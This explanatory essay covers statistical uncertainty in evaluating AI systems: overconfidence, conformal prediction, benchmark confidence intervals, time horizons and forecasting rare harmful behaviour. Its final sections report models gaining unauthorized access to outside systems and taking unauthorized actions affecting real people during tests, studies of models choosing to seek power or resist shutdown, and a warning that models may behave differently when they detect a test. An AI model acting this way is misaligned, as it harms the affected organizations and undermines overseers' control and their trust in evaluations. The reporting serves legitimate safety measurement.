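A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models the four options of multiple-choice questions one at a time, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely each option was to be right. Six open-weight models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, when the answer seemed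 to be their own. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points.

Three of every four options were wrong, and the model had not chosen them, so the experiment isolates the effect of apparent authorship. The effect also appeared on questions without answer options. A user can reduce a model's overconfidence by pasting its answer into a new message and asking whether it is correct, but some overconfidence remains. Only one of the four options was right, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's own.

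### Temperature scaling

In 2017, Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling, a simple way to correct stated probabilities. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The developer picks the T that works best on questions with known answers. With two options and T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

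A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards an even split, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Correcting the life-table results requires a temperature below 1. At T = 0.6, the 80.5% that models stated on the easiest questions would become 91%, close to the true 92.0%. But the 34.2% they stated on the hardest questions would fall only to 25%, compared with a true 9.6%. No single temperature can correct both the easiest and the hardest questions, and one that worked on old questions may not give the right confidence on new ones.

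### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. It treats the model as a black box and uses past misses to decide how much wider its intervals should be. The "split" version, which Epstein and colleagues applied to FermiEval, has four steps:

1. Hold out n questions with known answers, of the same kind as the questions to come, and ask the model for an interval from L to U on each.
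2. Score each interval by how far the true value y lies outside it, s = max(L − y, y − U). The score is negative if y is inside.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, called q, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Extend every new interval by q at both ends, so that it runs from L − q to U + q.

With 500 held-out questions and a target of 99%, k is 496, so q is the fifth-largest score. If the model's interval for that question missed the answer by three powers of ten, the method would widen a new interval from 10⁴–10⁶ to 10¹–10⁹. If a model's intervals are too wide, q is negative and the method narrows them.

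The proof works for a model of any quality. Suppose the new question comes from the same source as the n held-out ones, so that the order of all n + 1 questions is random. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. If it is among the k smallest, the extended interval contains the true value. The chance of this is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how k was chosen.

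The method needs enough held-out questions for a k-th score to exist. With 99 questions and a target of 99%, k = 0.99 × 100 = 99, so q is the largest score. With 98 questions, 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99, and there is no 99th score. Only an unlimited interval could then guarantee 99% coverage. In general, the number of held-out questions, n, must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for a 95% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

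On FermiEval, the repair brought every model's coverage close to its nominal level by widening the intervals. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at 99% fell from 238 to 109, but 109 is still very poor because the scale is in powers of ten. Either the repaired intervals were enormously wide or the few remaining misses were huge. The repair extends every question's interval by the same amount, so a few very large misses in the held-out set make even the intervals for easy questions uselessly wide.

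Hobor and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each error by the width of the model's own interval, so that wide intervals are extended more than narrow ones. If the chosen ratio is 3, for instance, an interval from 40% to 50% around an estimate of 45% becomes 15% to 75%. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. However, each combination had at most 30 held-out questions, and fewer when the model declined to answer some. With 30 questions, k is also 30, so the single answer with the largest ratio of error to width determined how far every interval was extended. The team marked groups with fewer than 15 held-out answers as too small, although the 95% guarantee requires at least 19.

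### What a repaired 99% guarantees

The guarantee holds on average over all questions like the held-out ones and over all the held-out sets an evaluator might have drawn. An evaluator has only one such set, and the errors in it may happen to be unusually small. With 99 held-out questions and a target of 99%, about one set in seven produces intervals that contain the truth less than 98% of the time, which means they miss more than twice as often as the target allows.

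*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows this variation on multiple-choice questions, where conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of an interval. With a target of 90%, coverage from a single split of the data ranged from about 86% to 93.5%. For Jais, a model developed for Arabic, the sets contained around nine-tenths of the options on Arabic questions, so a doctor would learn little from them even if they nearly always included the right answer.

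The average can also hide poor coverage in one group, as it hid system B's rare cases. If a group makes up a share w of all questions, its miss rate can be as high as α/w without breaking the guarantee. With a 99% guarantee, a group that makes up 10% of cases could have only 90% coverage, and one that makes up 2% could have 50%. Such differences are likely in practice. Widening all the CausalDS intervals uniformly to reach 95% coverage on average would probably leave the noisiest tasks well below 95% and the clean ones above it.

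Evaluators can calibrate each group separately, as Hobor and colleagues did for each dataset, so that the guarantee holds within every group. But a 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 held-out cases in each group.

Without further assumptions, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual case and still give useful intervals. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved this in the early 2010s. Suppose a method promises 99% coverage for every patient, however outcomes depend on patients' records, and one patient's exact combination of age, weight and test results appears in none of the held-out records. Now imagine two worlds that differ only in the quantity to be predicted for patients like this one, which is 5 in the first world and 5,000 in the second.

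The held-out records look the same whether the true value is 5 or 5,000, so the method gives the same interval in both cases. To achieve its stated coverage in both, the interval must nearly always include 5 and 5,000. The same argument applies to any other pair of values, so the interval must nearly always include every possible value. A method can avoid this by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, but its stated coverage is then only as reliable as that assumption.

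### When the questions or the model change

The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because new questions are no longer interchangeable with the held-out ones. Like system B's accuracy, coverage falls when hard cases become more common. A method that covers all easy cases and 90% of hard ones has 99% coverage if a tenth of the cases are hard, but 95% if half are.

Changing the model has the same effect, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines four open models on multiple-choice questions, with a coverage target of 70%. In one test, each model was compressed and run at a particular temperature setting. Coverage was within two points of the target when calibration used the same configuration, but averaged between 48% and 55%, depending on the model, when calibration used other configurations.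 The worst case was 39%.

Users of such a system would have no obvious warning, because the mismatched sets were smaller than the correct ones (3.1 options instead of 5.3 for one model). The answers would have looked more precise but been less reliable. An operator who compresses a model or changes its settings therefore has to calibrate again, and a customer whose provider updates a model without notice can't know when to do so.

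## Benchmark scores: what a 95% confidence interval covers

Evaluators put intervals around their own test results too, and these can also be too narrow. Suppose an agent solves 24 of the 26 airline tasks from the Princeton study, a success rate of 92.3%. The textbook 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n),

where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a test result and the true rate. Here it is 5.2 points, so the interval runs from 82% to 103%, although no agent can solve 103% of its tasks.

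### Small tests and scores near 100%

Statisticians call this the normal interval because it assumes that scores from repeated tests would follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. For large tests that is nearly true, by the central limit theorem. But when an agent's true rate is close to 100%, bad luck can lower its score much further than good luck can raise it, so the curve is lopsided. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a lucky agent gets both a high score and a narrow interval.

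The lower end of the interval is also wrong, so cutting the interval off at 100% would not be enough. An agent with a true success rate of 82% would solve at least 24 of 26 tasks about 13% of the time, which is too often for a 95% interval to exclude lower rates.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, tests each possible true rate p with the standard error that p itself implies. It contains every p for which

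|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Solving this for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If an agent completes 24 of 26 tasks, it scores 92%, and the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 76% to 98%. The midpoint is 87%, about what the agent would score with two more successes and two more failures. The lower end matters to a buyer because an agent with a true rate of 76% fails about three times as often as its score suggests.

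Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal interval for language models on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many important tests are that small, including the AIME mathematics contest, with 15 problems, and MLE-Bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions. The normal interval extends above 100% for 23 to 25 successes on a test of 26 tasks, and for 97 to 99 right answers on a test of 100 questions. With a perfect score, it shrinks to a single point at 100%, which the next section discusses.

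To measure coverage, the team simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals, which many evaluators use instead, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

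That 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the normal interval does much worse when accuracy is close to 100%. If a model's true accuracy is 99%, it will make no errors on about 37% of 100-question tests, and the interval then misses the true accuracy. Its coverage is therefore about 63%, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After s right answers and f wrong ones, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For a score of 24 out of 26, both intervals run from 76% to 98%. The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its interval tends to be wider than necessary. For the same score, it runs from 75% to 99%.

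The simulation favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because it draws the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. However, when the team drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the truth at least as often as the normal ones. The team doesn't say how many questions a benchmark needs before the normal interval becomes reliable. For a score of 84% on 164 questions, the normal interval differs from the Wilson interval by less than a percentage point, but there is little reason to risk using it when the better methods are just as easy to compute.

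### Questions that come in groups

The intervals above assume that the questions are independent. Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in families of four, and a model that fails one prompt may be more likely to fail the others in its family. If the prompts were independent, a score of 97% would have a margin of error of 1.4 points either way. If the results of two prompts in a family have a correlation of ρ, and each family has m prompts, the variance (the square of the standard error) is larger by a factor of

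1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5. The margin grows by a factor of √2.5, to 2.3 points, the same margin an exam with only 218 independent prompts would have. The true correlation is probably much lower for the leading models, because their failures were scattered across families.

Evaluators can let the data settle this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model tests:

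SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to do well on some groups and badly on others, most of the products in the sum are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error about tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it almost doubled.

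Repeated answers to one question form a group too. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 3,264 answers on Humanity's First Exam, six for each question. Nearly all of its errors recurred in every run, so the extra runs added little information about how it would do on other questions. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each question and calculating the standard error from those averages, which gives a margin of 1.2 points. Treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of only 0.5 points.

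With K runs of each of n questions, the variance of the score is

(variance between questions + average run-to-run variance / K) / n.

Extra runs therefore reduce only the second part, while extra questions reduce both. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, running each question four times instead of once halves the total variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it.

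Setting the temperature to zero also makes runs more alike, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread of chances, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of getting each question right becomes either 0% or 100%. This triples the variance between questions, which more runs cannot reduce.

Clustered standard errors also rely on large samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) makes the standard corrections easy to apply. It uses decades-old methods to calculate clustered and paired standard errors from a table of per-question results.

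### Comparing two models

Suppose model E gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and model F gets 880. Their separate 95% intervals, 88.1% to 91.9% and 86.0% to 90.0%, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the test doesn't show which model is more accurate. An unpaired comparison, which adds the two variances, supports that conclusion, because its 95% interval for E's lead runs from −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points and includes zero.

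But both models answered the same questions, and some of those are hard for any model. Say both are right on 860 questions, only E on 40, only F on 20, and neither on 80. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two scores on each question, which is zero for 940 of them, and calculates the standard error of those differences. E's lead then lies between 0.5 and 3.5 points, so the test does favour E. In general,

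SE² (difference) = SE²(E) + SE²(F) − 2 × SE(E) × SE(F) × correlation,

where the correlation is between the two models' scores on the same questions. It is usually positive, which makes the paired interval narrower at no extra cost.

A paired comparison needs both models' results on every question, or at least the correlation between them, but developers often publish only the overall scores. Miller asks developers to report paired differences, standard errors and correlations whenever they compare models. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version because the standard paired interval was too narrow in their simulations.

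### These questions, or all questions of the kind

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

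An agent that solves the same 24 of 26 airline tasks on every run has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 92.3%. The Wilson interval of 76% to 98% is for its generalized accuracy, because another 26 tasks might have been harder or easier. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on the exam's 544 prompts is known to within about 0.1 points from six runs, while the margin for similar prompts is 1.2 points.

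Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* notes about some of the 22 models it compares. A reader comparing models on a particular exam needs the narrower interval, for benchmark accuracy. Buyers nearly always need the wider interval, for generalized accuracy, because their own tasks are not in the test.

Keller and colleagues also show how to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty. Its intervals are narrower than those from simple averages but require more assumptions about how difficulty varies. The method can also separate persistent errors from intermittent ones. For example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning questions, one about data tables and one about logical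 fallacies. Their results on the table questions varied less from run to run but more from question to question.

Official advice on running benchmarks is less settled. In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. It recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals, run each question several times, and work out beforehand how many questions they need. For risk assessments, it suggests worst-case statistics as an alternative to average accuracy.

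It also tells evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of a benchmark and report results from a separate part, typically 20% to 30% of the questions. This prevents them from fitting the prompts to the questions they report on, but a 500-question benchmark then has only 100 to 150 questions for the reported score. The margin of error roughly doubles, and the normal interval becomes less reliable.

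### Errors outside the interval

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the selection of questions and in the model's answers, but not for errors that would recur with a new set of questions.

Wrong answer keys are a common source of error that a confidence interval doesn't cover. NIST's and Miller's methods would not have corrected for the faults in almost half of the original airline tasks, and Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. Suppose a model is 97% accurate, but the key is wrong for 3% of the questions and the test marks every correct answer to those questions wrong. The model will score about 94%. With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from 93.6% to 94.6%, and a larger test would only narrow it around the wrong figure.

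Even generalized accuracy refers only to questions like those in the test. A confidence interval for accuracy on airline bookings does not apply to hotel bookings, however many airline tasks the test includes.

Leaked questions raise scores without widening the confidence interval. The questions may have been in a model's training data, or an agent may find the answers online during the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private and cutting off internet access where a task does not need it. It also warns that models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

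The system can also change after the test, as the compressed models in the previous section did. The same model can also have materially different abilities depending on which provider serves it. The interval applies to the version and settings the evaluator tested, so a report needs to record both.

### METR's task-length estimates

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, expresses their ability as a length of time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results:

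chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval is wide because there are few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of 66 hours depends on extending the curve far beyond the longest task. METR does account for the grouping of similar tasks, by resampling whole families of them.

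But METR calculates the interval as if the human times were exact. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of three of the task's true length in only 80% of cases. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Most such changes leave the horizons within the published intervals.

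*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

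Increasing the human time a task takes by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By November 2026, METR's researchers were describing the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

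### Certifying a system from a small sample

A company that wants to deploy an AI system may prefer a single pass mark to all these intervals. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes one, called the reliability level. The evaluator asks the system each of n questions several times, for example ten, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. Then

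reliability level = (questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable) / (n + 1).

The added 1 comes from conformal prediction, the method described in the previous section. The same data also yield sets of candidate answers. Each set is guaranteed, with at least the chosen probability, to include an acceptable answer or carry a flag that the right answer may be missing. The levels for five models on five benchmarks ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%.

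Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a point estimate and calculates that it overstates the true rate in 40% to 47% of samples, so the coverage guarantee does not make it a guaranteed minimum. An estimate should be too high about as often as it is too low, but the word "certification" suggests something stronger. The November 2026 revision therefore adds a lower bound, using a method whose bounds fall below the true rate in at least 95% of samples. These bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 points below the reliability levels.

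The difference between the reliability level and its lower bound is larger in a smaller sample. If the most frequent answer is acceptable for 24 of 26 questions, the reliability level is 24/27, or 89%, but the lower bound is 78%. A company that requires 85% would approve the system if it used the reliability level but reject it if it used the lower bound.

Both figures are for the most frequent of several answers, so a customer who asks once may get a less reliable one. Repeating the question doesn't correct a persistent error and makes the wrong answer look more certain with every run. Someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable. When Mouzouni used a language model for this, with a single call for each answer, it approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers.

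## Rare harmful behaviour: what a test without failures shows

Safety tests often end in a perfect score. For example, an evaluator sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. The normal-approximation confidence interval for the refusal rate then shrinks to a single point at 100%, as if no failure were possible. The true failure rate can still be high enough to cause thousands of failures once millions of people use the model.

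### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and 3,000 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, an evaluator would need 30 million clean trials. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials, since the 99% bound is 4.6/n and the 99.9%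 bound is 6.9/n.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. People often have other reasons to think the rate is low. For example, if an agent has no permission to delete files, nobody needs 30 million trials to show that it won't delete any. But there is rarely such a strong argument for a language model that could produce a harmful text and so far hasn't.

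The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the evaluator notices every failure. If the 3,000 trials are 100 prompts with 30 answers each, and the model responds to each prompt the same way every time, then n is 100 and the bound is 3%. If the evaluator catches only a share d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(nd), so missing half the failures doubles the bound.

### Miles without a death

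Car makers met this problem before AI developers did. In 2013 American drivers covered nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they matched that rate. By the rule of three, they would need to drive 3 divided by the human death rate, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

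Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20% either way takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count shrinks in proportion to the square root of the count. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven over 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, almost as far as RAND's lower figure. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had there, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it reports 47 fewer in its data to March 2026, a reduction of 94%. The counts in the table follow from these figures, and the intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

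| Crashes | Miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 270 million | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or worse | 221 million | about 50 | about 3 | 94% (82% to 99%) |
| Fatal | 270 million | about 3 deaths | no separate figure | unknown |

The evidence is strong for injuries in general. For serious injuries, it is strong enough to show a large improvement, but three crashes are too few to say whether the cars are six times or eighty times as safe as human drivers.

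The American road death rate in 2024 was 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If nobody had died, the rule of three would put the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human rate. A single death would raise the bound to 1.8. The national rate is also a rough comparison for city taxis, because it includes rural roads and motorways.

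A car that avoids serious crashes probably also avoids fatal ones, but this depends on deaths making up about the same share of serious crashes for software as for people. A fault that appears only at freeway speed could kill somebody without first causing a series of minor collisions. In August 2026 Waymo was about to begin driverless tests on freeways in Dallas, a city outside the five areas in its statistics. The existing miles are weaker evidence of safety on those roads, and of the safety of any new version of the software.

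### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models receive billions of queries a day, while safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands. To address this difference, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each test query than whether the model passed or failed. A model that refuses a request once may comply if asked often enough. They call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Even if a model refused every query in a test, some of those queries could have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and others one in a billion.

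Their method has four steps:

1. Take m test queries, such as 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each. This can mean sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones, or calculating the probability the model gives to one particular harmful text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
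4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability, Q(n).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line.

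Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The probability would then be about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000, and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million. An evaluator who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

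Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment with n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The forecast is Q(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5. It counts the queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer is harmful when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

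Aggregate risk can be high when the other two are low. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of only 0.03%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

### How good the forecasts are

The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per substance, and Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the straight line with a log-normal fit, which assumes that all the query scores follow a normal curve. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

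| Quantity | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety forecast. For worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The absolute errors were below 0.02 because nearly all the probabilities were tiny. Most of these probabilities were also for one exact wording of a harmful answer, which understates the real danger. When the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword, the error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the absolute error rose to 0.172.

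The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false comfort. The straight line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time.

The log-normal fit is too low because it takes its shape from the whole set of queries, most of which are far from producing harm, and because a normal curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. On a normal curve, one score in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 above it. A straight line through those two points puts the one-in-a-million score at 5.38, while the normal curve puts it at 4.75. The two scores differ by only 0.63, but on the normal curve a score of 5.38 occurs once in 27 million queries rather than once in a million. This is why the log-normal fit did so much worse on behaviour frequency than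 on worst-query risk.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the method works for models acting against their users' interests. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or resist being switched off. The forecasts of how many system prompts would lead to that option were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

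All of this assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That was true in the experiments because the team drew both sets from the same pool. In deployment, attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six orders of magnitude, with no way to check that it stays straight over that range.

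### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail on real requests. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The risk score was the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

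One possible cause is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. The ten highest test scores then come only from ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better formula cannot correct for the missing prompts if scores on common prompts tell us little about the rare ones.

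The method therefore changes the model itself, to make its failures easier to forecast. Each round of training randomly divides the inputs into a small set, which stands in for the safety test, and a large set, which stands in for deployment. It fits the line to the highest risk scores in the small set, measures how far the highest scores in the large set lie from that line, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Failures could also become easier to forecast if the model failed more often, so the training discards any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk score. Another term in the training objective keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

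In the main language experiment, a model had a password in its instructions and orders never to reveal it. The new training method cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to lower its risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the error by less than a factor of 6. The new method lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for lower risk did. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method had less of an advantage. It reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a better score. With a correction afterwards, the reduction was a factor of 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

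On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training also helped, but less. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, squared error improved by a median factor of 3.3. In one example, a forecast that had been 1.8 orders of magnitude too low came within 0.3 orders of magnitude of the true value.

Training can't remove part of the error. The highest scores in any small sample vary by chance, and this noise differs between models only in its scale. With the standard method, the noise makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their line overestimated more often than it underestimated.

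A more serious limit is that the training set has to include the rare kind of input, because otherwise there is no error to train on. The method can help when developers know which kind of failure they fear and can collect or generate examples for training, even if a later safety test is too small to contain any. It offers little protection against a danger nobody has thought of. The largest model in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters, and a password game is very different from giving an agent access to a company's servers.

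### Counting failures afterwards

Both papers check their forecasts against held-back inputs rather than failures in real use. The incidents that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated in 2026 come closer to a count of such failures, although they also happened in tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such cases. A fourth was in a batch of transcripts that the scan had overlooked. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found the same four cases, but no others of similar severity.

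Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither figure shows how likely Claude is to do this when it has the chance. All four incidents took place in tests from the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts offered no comparable opportunity, so including them lowers the rate without adding much evidence.

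The search caught all four known incidents, but four is too few to rule out that it missed as many incidents as it found. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four one time in twenty.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it gave a forecast in words, describing the level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. AISI then gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate for that exercise under those conditions was 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%.

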